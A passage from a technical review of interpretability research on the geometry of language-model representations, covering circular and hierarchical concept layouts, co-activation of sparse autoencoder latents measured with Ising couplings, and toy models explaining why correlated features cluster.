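These results don't directly predict the geometry of SAE dictionaries. The right angles disappear under the ordinary inner product, which decoder heatmaps use, and the whitening method works only at the final layer and only for concepts whose words are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) avoids the whitening method's limits by learning a map from a child concept's activation at an earlier layer to its parent's activation at a later one, so it can handle pairs such as "Babe Ruth" and "baseball player".

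### Families of languages

*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma et al., 2026) applied the same method to four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese) in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. Averaging the differences between translated words gave a direction for each of the 28 language pairs, such as English to French. These directions generalised to word pairs left out of the average, although the signal was weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish.

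Most pairs of directions with no language in common were close to orthogonal after whitening, and the exceptions tended to involve similar languages. A hierarchy should produce some exceptions. For example, the directions from English to French and from German to Spanish should overlap because both include the step from Germanic to Romance.

In all three models, the vectors for the four languages in each family formed a tetrahedron roughly at right angles to the family's direction. The objections raised above apply to both findings, because four vectors almost always form a tetrahedron, and a family vector estimated from all the family's words tends to be at right angles to the differences among its languages.

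Within each tetrahedron, more closely related languages were nearer to each other. A graph with weighted edges could encode this, but a prior that treats all members of a block alike would not. Adding a language direction shifted the logits towards that language but gave little control over the text the model then wrote.

### Circles of days and months

In these hierarchies, each concept still has its own vector. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts that need several dimensions at once. They define a feature as a function that maps each input on which the feature is active to a point with one or more coordinates. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together, and irreducible otherwise. For example,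 latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and dog breeds could be parts that are never active together.

Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores for features in a plane. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

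Seven days spaced evenly around a circle meet the definition. The two coordinates are dependent however the axes are rotated, because knowing one narrows the seven days to at most two. But if all days are equally common, the coordinates are uncorrelated and the variance is the same in every direction, so a block-diagonal covariance would have only zeros off the diagonal in the block for these two coordinates. They are linked instead because both are used when a text mentions a day, and together they keep a fixed distance from the centre. A prior for this shape should activate the plane as a unit and leave the position inside it free, which is the idea behind block sparsity.

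Engels and colleagues first found such circles using SAEs, by clustering decoder directions and reconstructing the activations from one cluster at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay on a circle in order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components because the first tracked the feature's overall intensity. The full shape was therefore closer to a cone. Among 1,000 GPT-2 clusters ranked by a combination of the two scores, days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th.

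To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 day questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 got 8 and 10 right, about as many as it would by guessing, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

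The intervention on Llama and Mistral had three steps:

1. Reduce the activations at the day or month token to their first five principal components, and fit a linear map from these to positions on a circle.
2. Replace the position of the original day, say Monday, with that of another, say Thursday.
3. Set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, so that no other trace of Monday remains.

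In the early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the entire activation did, and usually more than replacing all five components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

The fitted circle alone is weak evidence that the days lie on one. Seven averages vary in at most six dimensions around their common mean, so a linear map from five dimensions could place even randomly arranged days fairly near a circle. This is harder with twelve months. Plots of the first two principal components are stronger evidence because they show circles without any fitting. Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points across the plane, including inside the circle, and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

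The plane from the SAE cluster provides another check because it was not fitted to these prompts. At layer 8 of Mistral, a circle fitted within this plane worked slightly less well than one fitted directly to the activations. The average logit difference between the old and new answers was −2.01 for the SAE circle and −2.58 for the other. When the researchers used both circles at layer 6 without refitting, the SAE circle gave −2.32, while the other had almost no effect (0.03). The SAE plane therefore seems to capture something that is not specific to one layer.

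In Mistral's layer 30, "very early on Monday" was closer to Sunday on the circle, and "very late on Monday" was closer to Tuesday. This suggests that positions between the seven days also have meaning.

### Lines, helices and curved surfaces

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B represents several non-cyclic concepts. For most of these concepts, they filled a sentence template, such as "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside", with many values, recorded the last token's activation at layer 19, and plotted the principal components.

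| Concept | Number of examples | Reported shape |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 150 | line |
| Age | 99 | line |
| Day of the week | 420 | circle |
| Year | 199 | helix |
| Colour, from hex codes | about 900 | paraboloid |
| Place, from coordinates | about 4,000 | hierarchical tree |

Bhalla and colleagues call these shapes manifolds, a word they describe as "partly convention" and "partly hope". They model an activation as a sum of points, one from each of the few active manifolds. A manifold can occupy more dimensions than the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. For example, one coordinate locates a point on a circle or a helix, but the circle occupies two dimensions and the helix three. A block in a prior would have to be large enough for all the dimensions the shape occupies.

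The researchers then tested whether the layout affects the output. They divided each concept's range into five to ten bins and averaged the activations in each. They moved an activation from one average to the next in small steps while tracking the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly and predictably.

Smooth changes in the output are to be expected, because small changes in an activation usually have small effects. The expected words also appear along the route, which is better evidence that these directions carry the concept. The experiment provides weaker evidence that the curvature matters. A test of that would compare the curved route with a straight shortcut, for instance from Monday directly to Thursday, and check whether only the curved route makes Tuesday and Wednesday likely on the way. Temperature and age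 are reported as lines, so a single direction may be enough for each, as the linear representation hypothesis assumes. Ordinary SAEs tend to divide the curved shapes among many latents, which is one reason to look at the activations first.

### Scales that share a few dimensions

Unlike the concepts discussed so far, many adjectives do not belong to clear families. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) examined 32 scales, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, using a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States had rated 360 words. Each word had about 24 ratings on each scale.

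For every word, the researchers averaged a model's activations over four short prompts, such as "Tell me about" followed by the word. They computed an axis for each scale by averaging the differences between the two words in each of ten antonym pairs. They report results for layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B, and similar results for two Qwen3 models.

A word's position along an axis correlated with its human ratings on that scale, with correlations ranging from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. When people's ratings on two scales were correlated, the two axes tended to have a high cosine similarity. The first three principal components of the 32 axes explained more than 45% of their variance in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. Three components would explain only 9.4% if the axes were orthogonal and of equal length. That baseline is somewhat low, because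 axes made from random word pairs would probably overlap too, but such overlap would not explain the match with people's ratings.

The overlap also affected behaviour. Kozlowski and Boutyline shifted a word's activations along one axis, by a third of the activation's length, and asked the model to choose between the two ends of another scale. The more similar the two axes were, the larger the side effect on the model's choice. Shifting a word towards "beautiful", for example, may also make the model more likely to call it soft. Side effects were much smaller in the 70B model, but so were the intended effects.

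This fits poorly with the definition used by Park and colleagues. Beauty and softness can vary independently, since some soft things are ugly, so a proper vector for beauty should not change softness. The model may link the two concepts, or the averaged antonym pairs may contain a general good–bad component that a more careful estimate would remove. Kozlowski and Boutyline used ordinary cosines in middle layers, so their results cannot show which explanation is correct.

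If the links between the scales are in the model, a covariance with a few components shared across all 32 scales would describe them better than blocks or a tree, because the scales share a few dimensions and also have parts of their own. One large block could hold them all, but it is unclear where it should end, since many other adjectives also imply good or bad.

### Hand-picked concepts and fixed prompts

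These studies show that structured layouts exist, but not how common they are. Days, temperatures and colours are natural choices because their order is known in advance. Engels and colleagues searched more broadly, and they say it is unclear why they did not find more interpretable features with several dimensions. There may be few of them, most may have more than two dimensions, or the clustering may miss them. If structured layouts are rare, a prior designed for circles and applied to a whole dictionary could distort thousands of latents that have no such structure.

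Templated prompts make a layout easier to see. If only the temperature changes from one prompt to the next, the top principal components can reflect little besides temperature and how its digits are written. In ordinary text, the same variation would be a small part of the total.

The wording around a concept also changes its position in activation space. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and in five others that drew attention to aspects such as sensory properties or feelings. In 23 models, they measured how far each word's activation moved from its neutral position. The movements shared a general direction but typically differed from it by about 40 to 50 degrees. Their first principal component explained only 7% to 15% of their variance. The direction of movement varied more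 for abstract words than for concrete ones.

A layout measured with one prompt template may change shape under another. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that their four prompts performed similarly, but all four are about the word itself. The circular layout of the days of the week has passed a somewhat harder test, since Engels and colleagues found it both in SAE reconstructions and in their arithmetic prompts.

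## Which features fire together, and whether that matches where they point

To build a prior over codes, a researcher needs to know which latents tend to be active together. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that cosine similarity between decoder directions does not test whether two latents are active on the same tokens. It is an appealing substitute because computing it takes only the SAE's weights and no text.

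Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that how often two latents fire together doesn't constrain the angle between their directions, or vice versa, even when reconstruction is perfect. In one of their two extreme examples, two latents share a direction but are never active together, because one handles weak activations and the other strong ones. In the other, two latents with orthogonal directions are always active together, at equal strength.

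Both codes are possible, but training would not necessarily produce them. An L1 penalty would eliminate the second by merging the two latents into one, as happens in absorption. The proof therefore does not show how well direction and activity agree in trained dictionaries.

### Families and clusters from joint activity

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to group latents by activity. They trained TopK SAEs on text embeddings of the abstracts of about 272,000 astronomy papers and 153,000 computer science papers. Each embedding is a single vector that summarises a whole abstract.

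For each pair of latents, they calculated the share of abstracts activating the first latent that also activated the second. They dropped shares below 0.1, kept the strongest links that form a tree, and pointed each link from the more common latent to the rarer one. Following the links from the top gives a "feature family", with a general parent and more specific children. They then removed the parents and repeated the procedure to find smaller families.

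The typical family had five to seven members. In the astronomy dictionaries, a parent and child were active together about 7 to 12 times as often as two children were. In the computer science dictionaries, the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5. The co-activation matrix therefore has blocks that are mostly empty apart from the parent's row and column. The workshop paper *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* calls this pattern a "sparse block diagonal". A covariance that links all members of a block equally would describe such a family badly.

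The evidence for the blocks is weaker. Co-activation was 1.8 to 8.4 times as high inside families as outside, but O'Neill and colleagues had built the families from the same counts, which guarantees some difference. When they weighted each co-activation by how strongly the two latents fired, the ratio fell to about 1 in two of the three computer science dictionaries. The threshold also makes common latents more likely to be chosen as parents. A latent active on 15% of abstracts would pass it with nearly every other latent, even if all the latents fired independently.

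The same year, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often pairs of latents were active on the same token in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. They linked latents by Jaccard similarity, which corrects for how often each latent is active, and removed weak links until no connected cluster had more than 200 latents. Most latents ended up with no links. Many pairs were active together much less often than they would be if they were independent, and a smaller number of pairs were active together more often. As the GPT-2 dictionaries grew from 768 to 49,152 latents, the clusters became smaller and fewer.

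Although the cutoff partly determines how many latents look isolated, these results suggest that most latents in a large dictionary would need no block. The remaining clusters can be meaningful. In one from Gemma, latents for "some of" and "all of" were both active on "many of", and the text moved towards "almost all of" as the "some of" latent weakened relative to the "all of" latent.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

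The quantifier cluster looks like a short line of meanings that two latents cover between them. Bhalla and colleagues, who found lines, circles and other manifolds in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, developed a theory of how latents can divide such a shape. It has three regimes, illustrated here with the days of the week:

| Regime | Latents for the days | Activity on a given day |
|---|---|---|
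| Capture | two or three | the same small group every time |
| Shattering | seven | one latent per day |
| Dilution | perhaps twenty | several latents, partly shared with other days |

Capture has a precise definition. An SAE captures a manifold at precision ε if there is a fixed group S of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, such that

‖x − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on the manifold, summing over the latents i in S

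where zᵢ is the activity of latent i and dᵢ its decoder direction. The group then acts as a coordinate system for the whole shape. In the other two regimes, latents respond to particular regions, much as some cells in an animal's brain respond to particular places.

All three regimes can reconstruct activations well, so a low reconstruction error does not reveal which one an SAE is in. Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows under four conditions:

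1. The manifold lies in a flat k-dimensional subspace, possibly shifted from the origin.
2. Some k decoder directions span exactly this subspace.
3. No two decoder directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity above μ in absolute value, where μ < 1/(2k − 1).
4. The SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most λ.

The precision of the capture is then proportional to λ. However, the guarantee applies to an idealised procedure that builds each code one latent at a time, adding the direction that best matches what is still unexplained. A trained encoder computes its code in a single pass and may choose different latents.

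The second condition is a strong assumption because it requires that a compact group exist. The theorem adds only that sparse coding will use it. The third condition is also demanding, since μ must be below 1/3 for a circle, which occupies two dimensions, and below 1/5 for a helix. A single pair of similar directions anywhere in the dictionary violates it. Absorption creates such pairs, such as the merged latent and the "starts with S" latent, which had a cosine similarity of 0.71. Real dictionaries therefore probably fail this condition for most curved shapes.

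Another gap is that the proof allows negative activities, but most SAEs do not. With non-negative activities, two latents can reach only the wedge between their directions, so covering a circle centred on the origin takes at least three latents.

### Couplings between latents

To find the group of latents that serves one manifold, Bhalla and colleagues fit an Ising model, which physicists invented to describe magnets. They first reduce each code to a pattern of on and off states, with sᵢ = 1 if latent i is active and sᵢ = −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern the probability

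p(s) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

where the first sum runs over latents and the second over pairs. The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. A latent that is active on almost every token gets a large field, so the model needs no couplings to explain why it so often coincides with others.

The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the dependence between latents i and j once the states of all the others are known. If latent j switches on and nothing else changes, the odds that latent i is active are multiplied by exp(4Jᵢⱼ). A coupling of 0.5 raises the odds about sevenfold, −0.5 lowers them by the same factor, and 0 leaves them unchanged.

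Suppose that a latent for recipes has a coupling of 0.5 with a latent for ovens and with a latent for flour, which have no coupling with each other. With all fields at zero, recipes has a correlation of 0.46 with each of the other two. Ovens and flour still have a correlation of 0.21, because both are coupled to recipes. A graph of correlations would therefore join ovens and flour directly, while a graph of couplings would not.

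Computing the probabilities exactly would require summing over all 2⁵¹² possible patterns of 512 latents. Bhalla and colleagues instead choose the fields and couplings that best predict each latent's state from the others, with a penalty that discourages unnecessary couplings. They then look for groups of latents with strong couplings of either sign and check whether each group's codes vary mainly along a few dimensions.

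The signs of the couplings within a group suggest which regime it is in. Under capture, the same latents are active at every point of the manifold, so the couplings should be mostly positive. Under shattering, one latent being active rules out the others, so the couplings should be mostly negative. Dilution should give a mixture, because latents for the same region are active together and latents for distant regions exclude each other.

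This reading has exceptions. Dorrell showed that an SAE with non-negative activities may represent a single quantity with two opposite latents. These latents form a compact group but are never active together. In addition, the model can remove an indirect link only if some latent represents the link's cause. If no latent represented recipes, for example, the latents for ovens and flour would appear directly coupled.

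A zero coupling implies conditional independence only if every pattern of latent states has some probability. TopK violates this condition because it forbids all patterns with more than K active latents. BatchTopK is a better fit because it sets the limit for a whole batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

### A test with known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues first tried the method on synthetic data. They took eight kinds of shape (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments), made six versions of each, and placed these 48 manifolds in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, 3 to 25 of them active at a time, on two million such points.

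To measure how well the SAE captured a manifold, they picked decoder directions one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance in the manifold's contribution. They then kept only those latents' activities and checked how much of the true contribution the SAE still reconstructed. The SAE has captured a circle if two latents are enough to reconstruct nearly all of its contribution.

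The score peaked at about four active latents and fell with fewer or more. This is odd because the shapes need 2.6 dimensions each on average, so four of them need about ten coordinates, and a limit of four leaves only one latent per shape. The Ising couplings were more consistent with that estimate, forming clean blocks that matched the true manifolds when 8 to 16 latents were active. With fewer, manifolds shared latents and the blocks were faint, and with more, the blocks broke into pieces. The researchers could recover the shapes without using the labels by decoding through the groups of latents.

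The data were easier than a language model's in two ways. First, the 48 manifolds need about 126 dimensions in total, so 128 dimensions could have held them all at right angles. A language model has to store far more concepts relative to its size. Second, the manifolds appeared independently, except that exactly four were present at a time. Couplings are used instead of raw co-activation mainly to separate latents that represent the same manifold from latents whose concepts merely occur together. Independent manifolds produce few latents of the second kind, so raw co-activation might have shown the same blocks.

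### Dilution in Llama

For Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on activations from layer 19, using 500 million tokens of The Pile:

- standard SAEs with an L1 penalty
- JumpReLU, in which each latent has its own threshold for becoming active
- TopK
- BatchTopK
- Matryoshka, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one

The researchers repeated the capture test on manifolds such as days, years, colours and temperatures, using dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 latents. As they added latents, the reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions each manifold occupies, which they interpret as dilution. Because they averaged the results over manifolds and SAE types, they could have missed a concept that one type captured compactly.

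The activity of single latents supports the same conclusion. Different latents were strongest for different days of the week. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* reports that, for temperatures, a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" was active at one end of the range and a latent for extreme heat at the other. For years, most SAEs had some latents that followed the last digit, and so were active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

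A large group of latents for one structure is not always a failure. When the feature is the year, the last digit and the decade are each meaningful, so an SAE might reasonably encode them separately, and a compact block for the whole helix would hide that division.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared the SAEs with one another. The SAEs' decoder directions matched poorly, as did their activities on random text, but their activities on inputs from a single manifold agreed strongly. This fits the earlier finding that unstable latents can span a stable subspace, and it suggests that groups of latents may be more reproducible than individual latents. Some of this agreement is expected, because any SAE that reconstructs a manifold well must preserve the manifold's layout somewhere in its code.

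### Five measures on nine latents

The researchers then asked which similarity measure best shows that latents belong to the same manifold. For each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature), they took the three latents that best represented it, then calculated five 9×9 similarity matrices. A good measure should give three bright blocks, one per concept.

| Measure | What it compares | Clear blocks? |
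|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | the directions of two latents | no |
| Pearson correlation | the strengths of their activities | no |
| Pointwise mutual information | joint activity relative to chance | not among the clearest |
| Conditional co-activation | how often one is active, given that the other is | yes |
| Ising coupling | dependence that remains, given all other latents | yes |

The failure of cosine similarity fits the theory. The theorem requires latents that capture a manifold to be far from parallel, and latents that cover different parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. Pearson correlation may fail because one latent can weaken as another strengthens, for example as a temperature rises from cool to mild. This lowers their correlation even if both stay active.

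Under pure shattering, latents of the same concept would never be active together, so their block would be dark. The bright blocks found with conditional co-activation therefore suggest that these latents are sometimes active together, as they should be under dilution.

But nine latents give only nine pairs within concepts and 27 across them. Bhalla and colleagues judged the blocks by eye from the heatmaps, and did not shuffle the labels to see how often equally good blocks would appear by chance. The three concepts are also unrelated, which makes them easy to separate. Days, months and years would be a harder test, because their latents are often active in the same sentences.

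The choice of latents may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. If the researchers used the same step-by-step method as in the capture test, each step removed the directions already chosen and so favoured a latent that pointed elsewhere. Three latents chosen this way will tend to have low cosine similarities with each other, whatever the similarities within the full group.

Finally, they applied the Ising method to a BatchTopK SAE without specifying which concepts to look for. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for degrees of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. These examples show that the method can find real structure, but they don't show how many of its groups are meaningless. The researchers call this kind of recovery "possible but unreliable".

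### Passages and tokens

The comparison seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that latents active in the same passages also lie near each other. Besides examining the lobes, they measured the phi coefficient between each latent and its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it was higher than between random pairs. The difference was less clear in layer 0.

Both findings can hold partly because Li and colleagues counted joint activity by blocks of 256 tokens. Suppose ten of 1,000 such blocks are about schedules, and only in those ten is a latent for Monday active on two tokens and a latent for Thursday on two others. Their phi coefficient is 1 when counted by block, because they always appear together, but about −0.0001 when counted by token, because they never coincide. Two latents can thus share a subject, and perhaps a region of activation space,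 without ever being active on the same token.

The findings also differ in resolution. Knowing which of three equally large lobes a latent belongs to provides about 1.6 bits of information, while picking out one group of seven among 16,384 latents takes about 11 bits. Directions could therefore predict the lobe perfectly and still give almost no information about which latents within it belong together.

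Splitting and absorption can reverse the relation at the smallest scale. In the model of splitting that Suvorikova and colleagues use, a general latent splits into several that share its direction and divide its tokens among them. These latents have the highest possible cosine similarity but are never active together. *Broken Latents* reports a similar effect of absorption in a toy SAE, where the latent for a parent feature was active only when the child feature was absent. Judging by how often their latents were active together, the two features would have seemed mutually exclusive, although the child never appeared without its parent.

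### Supplying a prior's groups and edges

A prior over codes should take its groups and edges from which features fire together on individual tokens. Decoder cosines can suggest candidates, and they are the right measure for a penalty on the feature directions. Co-occurrence counts over whole passages mostly identify features that share a subject, so they could support a broad prior on which topics are present, but not a block for the days of the week.

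Among the token-level measures, Ising couplings are the best choice in principle, because they remove indirect links and can show when two latents exclude each other. Estimating them takes a lot of compute, since a dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs. Conditional co-activation is a reasonable substitute where latents overlap, as long as the researcher compares it with how often the second latent is active overall. Otherwise, common latents would appear linked to everything.

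Exclusion is hard to measure on ordinary text with either method. In the schedule example, independent latents would fire together on an expected 0.0016 tokens out of 256,000, so finding no such tokens is no evidence that the latents exclude each other. Exclusion is much easier to see with inputs that vary a single concept, such as Bhalla and colleagues' prompts about days. But these inputs require knowing the concept in advance, so they can supply only some of a prior's groups.

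A prior built from the measured couplings must also account for their signs. Ignoring the signs is sensible when the aim is to find all the latents that serve one manifold. But using the unsigned values as edge weights in an ordinary graph Laplacian would push the latents for Monday and Thursday towards equal activity, although a token that mentions one usually does not mention the other. Only positive couplings should become edges in such a Laplacian. For a family of mutually exclusive latents, the measurement supports grouping them by their shared subspace without requiring them to be active together.

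Even a well-measured graph depends on the SAE that produced it. If that SAE has absorbed "dog" into its latents for breeds, the graph will lack the link between "dog" and "labrador", and a prior built from the graph would make the next SAE more likely to repeat the error. A link is safer to use if it appears across several seeds and SAE types, although absorption is common enough that all of those SAEs may be missing the same link.

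## Why related features end up close together

Clusters, circles and hierarchies of related features are hard to explain from measurements on large models, because nobody has a list of a model's true features. Researchers therefore study small models whose features they choose themselves. These models show when features that are active together get similar directions.

### Interference as noise

In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, a list f of d feature values passes through a layer of only m numbers and comes out as

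f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Column wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. An active feature j shifts the reconstruction of feature i by fⱼ times the dot product wᵢ · wⱼ. If features are rare and independent, this interference carries no information about feature i. Training then favours dot products that are small or negative, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero and a negative bias b removes small positive ones.

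The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, at strength 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which recovers the input exactly. If all three are active at equal strength, which is unlikely when features are rare, their vectors sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

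Some overlap is unavoidable. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared cosines, summed over all ordered pairs, come to at least d(d − m)/m. For six directions in a plane the minimum is 12, which is reached both by a regular hexagon and by two perpendicular groups of three identical directions. The bound therefore sets a minimum for the total overlap but doesn't determine whether it is spread over many pairs or concentrated in a few.

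Elhage and colleagues also tried sets of features that switch on and off together, with independent strengths. The networks tended to give the features in a set orthogonal directions when there was room, and similar directions when there wasn't. With two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, each set formed its own nearly orthogonal basis. With three pairs of features in two dimensions, the features in a pair kept distinct directions when they were active at most 5% of the time, but every pair merged into a single direction when they were active 25% to 50% of the time. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions.

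By this account, features that are often active together should overlap as little as the available space allows, so the clusters in real dictionaries need a further explanation.

### Interference as evidence

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, offer one. They write the reconstruction of feature i as

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ(wᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ), summing over every j other than i

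The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. In real text, other features are informative about the one being reconstructed. For example, a passage that contains "December" is more likely than most to contain "Christmas", so a positive dot product between the two directions usually moves the reconstruction of "Christmas" towards the correct value. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

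The effect is easiest to analyse without the ReLU. The best linear autoencoder projects the mean-centred data onto their top m principal components, and WᵀW is the matrix of that projection. If the data vary only along those components, the reconstruction is perfect. Feature i contributes ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ to its own reconstruction, so interference from the other features must supply the remaining (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ.

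Suppose six features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, form two groups of three. The correlation is 0.8 between features in the same group and 0 between features in different groups, so the covariance matrix is block-diagonal. Each block has one eigenvalue of 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6, for the average of the group, and two of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, for differences within the group.

With two dimensions, a linear autoencoder keeps the two group averages, which hold 5.2 of the total variance of 6, or 87%. It reconstructs every feature as the average of its group, so the three directions in a group are identical (cosine 1) and perpendicular to those of the other group (cosine 0). If one feature has the value 1, its own signal contributes 1/3 to its reconstruction. The other two features in its group have an expected value of 0.8 each, so their interference contributes 0.53 on average, which is more than half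 of the reconstruction.

With six dimensions, the autoencoder can give every feature its own orthogonal direction and reconstruct the data perfectly. All the cosines are then 0, although the correlations have not changed. Correlated features therefore don't always have similar directions, and a heatmap of cosines would show the two groups in the small autoencoder but not in the large one.

With four dimensions, the best solution isn't unique. The autoencoder can keep the two group averages and any two of the four remaining components, which together capture 93% of the variance. If both of the extra components belong to the same group, that group's directions are orthogonal while the other group's are identical, even though the two groups have the same statistics.

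Weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks weights towards zero, can bring the groups back without a narrow layer. Its effect in this example is easy to calculate if it enters the loss as λ times the sum of the squared weights. Keeping a share p of a component with variance s then costs

s(1 − p)² + λp

The best share is 1 − λ/(2s), or 0 if that is negative. Any component with a variance below λ/2 disappears.

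| Dimensions | λ | Variance kept | Cosine within a group | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 87% | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 97% | 0.24 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 86% | 1 | 1.8 |

In the last row, the differences within groups have vanished and the six-dimensional autoencoder uses only two of its dimensions. The cosine across groups is 0 in every row.

The last column illustrates the general argument that Prieto and colleagues make about weights. A network that relies on the ReLU to remove interference needs a direction of length about 1 for each of the d features it represents, so its squared weights add up to about d. For a projection onto m components, the sum is only m. With 10,000 features and 200 dimensions, the sums are about 10,000 and 200. But the projection also loses all variance outside its components, so the comparison strongly favours constructive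 interference only when a few components hold most of the variance.

A ReLU can make grouping unnecessary even in a narrow layer. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent two sets of three co-occurring features in three dimensions. When the sets are rare, features in the same set have a correlation of about 0.75, close to the 0.8 above. Training often arranged the six features as an octahedron, with one set on three perpendicular axes and the other at the opposite ends. When only one set is active, the network reconstructs it exactly and the ReLU sets the other set's outputs to zero.

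Prieto and colleagues saw both outcomes in one experiment. They generated twelve artificial "month" features, each likely to be active at the same time as its neighbours in the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder arranged the features in a circle, as a linear one would. With six to ten dimensions it formed opposite pairs, and with twelve the directions became orthogonal. As Shi and colleagues put it, the outcome depends on the distribution of the features and the training objective, "rather than on correlation alone".

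### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

To get realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues split WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs. For each chunk, they recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared, ignoring word order and repetition. Each word is one feature, with the value 1 if it appeared and 0 if it didn't. They trained the ReLU autoencoder on about 1.6 million of these lists of 1s and 0s.

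With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters such as verbs, names and sports. The science cluster contained smaller ones for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay, as in the six-feature example. This evidence comes from UMAP plots, which, like t-SNE plots, show neighbours better than distances.

Direct measurements of two groups of words give firmer evidence. The researchers tracked the dot products among the twelve months and among the first ten Roman numerals as they widened the layer. The months became nearly orthogonal first, at a width where the numerals still overlapped in an ordered way. A single network can therefore have clear geometric structure for one group of words and almost none for another.

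The clearest evidence for constructive interference is that some words are reconstructed better in context than alone. If interference were only noise, other words should make the reconstruction worse. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, R² (the share of a feature's variance that the reconstruction explains) was near zero when each word appeared alone, but above 0.5 in real chunks of text. The other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the chunks containing it. When "Christmas" appeared alone, its reconstructed value was only 0.2 instead of the correct 1, and in context, words such as "December" supplied much of the rest.

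In a chunk about the band that never uses the word "Beatles", the related words raise the network's reconstructed value for "Beatles", and the negative bias and ReLU are still needed to bring it back to zero. This same correction makes the network reconstruct "Beatles" poorly when the word appears in an unusual context.

Prieto and colleagues also counted how many words a linear decoder could recover, using a threshold of 0.5. In a network with 800 dimensions, it recovered the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 needed a non-linear decoder, and the rest of the vocabulary presumably fell below the threshold with either decoder. The purely linear mechanism therefore accounts for a small part of the vocabulary, though constructive interference also helps words that need the ReLU.

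Even words with an R² below 0.3 fell into sensible clusters. Their positions come from the words around them, and the network has little information about whether the words themselves are present. So finding a feature direction in the right neighbourhood is weak evidence that a model represents that feature accurately.

In these experiments, features are "active together" when they are present in the same long passage. This fits the earlier result that decoder directions match joint activity when Li and colleagues count it over 256-token blocks.

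### Circles from symmetry

The months also formed a circle in the Wikipedia autoencoder, and in a second collection of web text the days of the week did the same. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive such circles mathematically for word embedding models. These models, of which word2vec is the best known, learn one vector per word from how often words appear near each other. The relevant statistic for words i and j is

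Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

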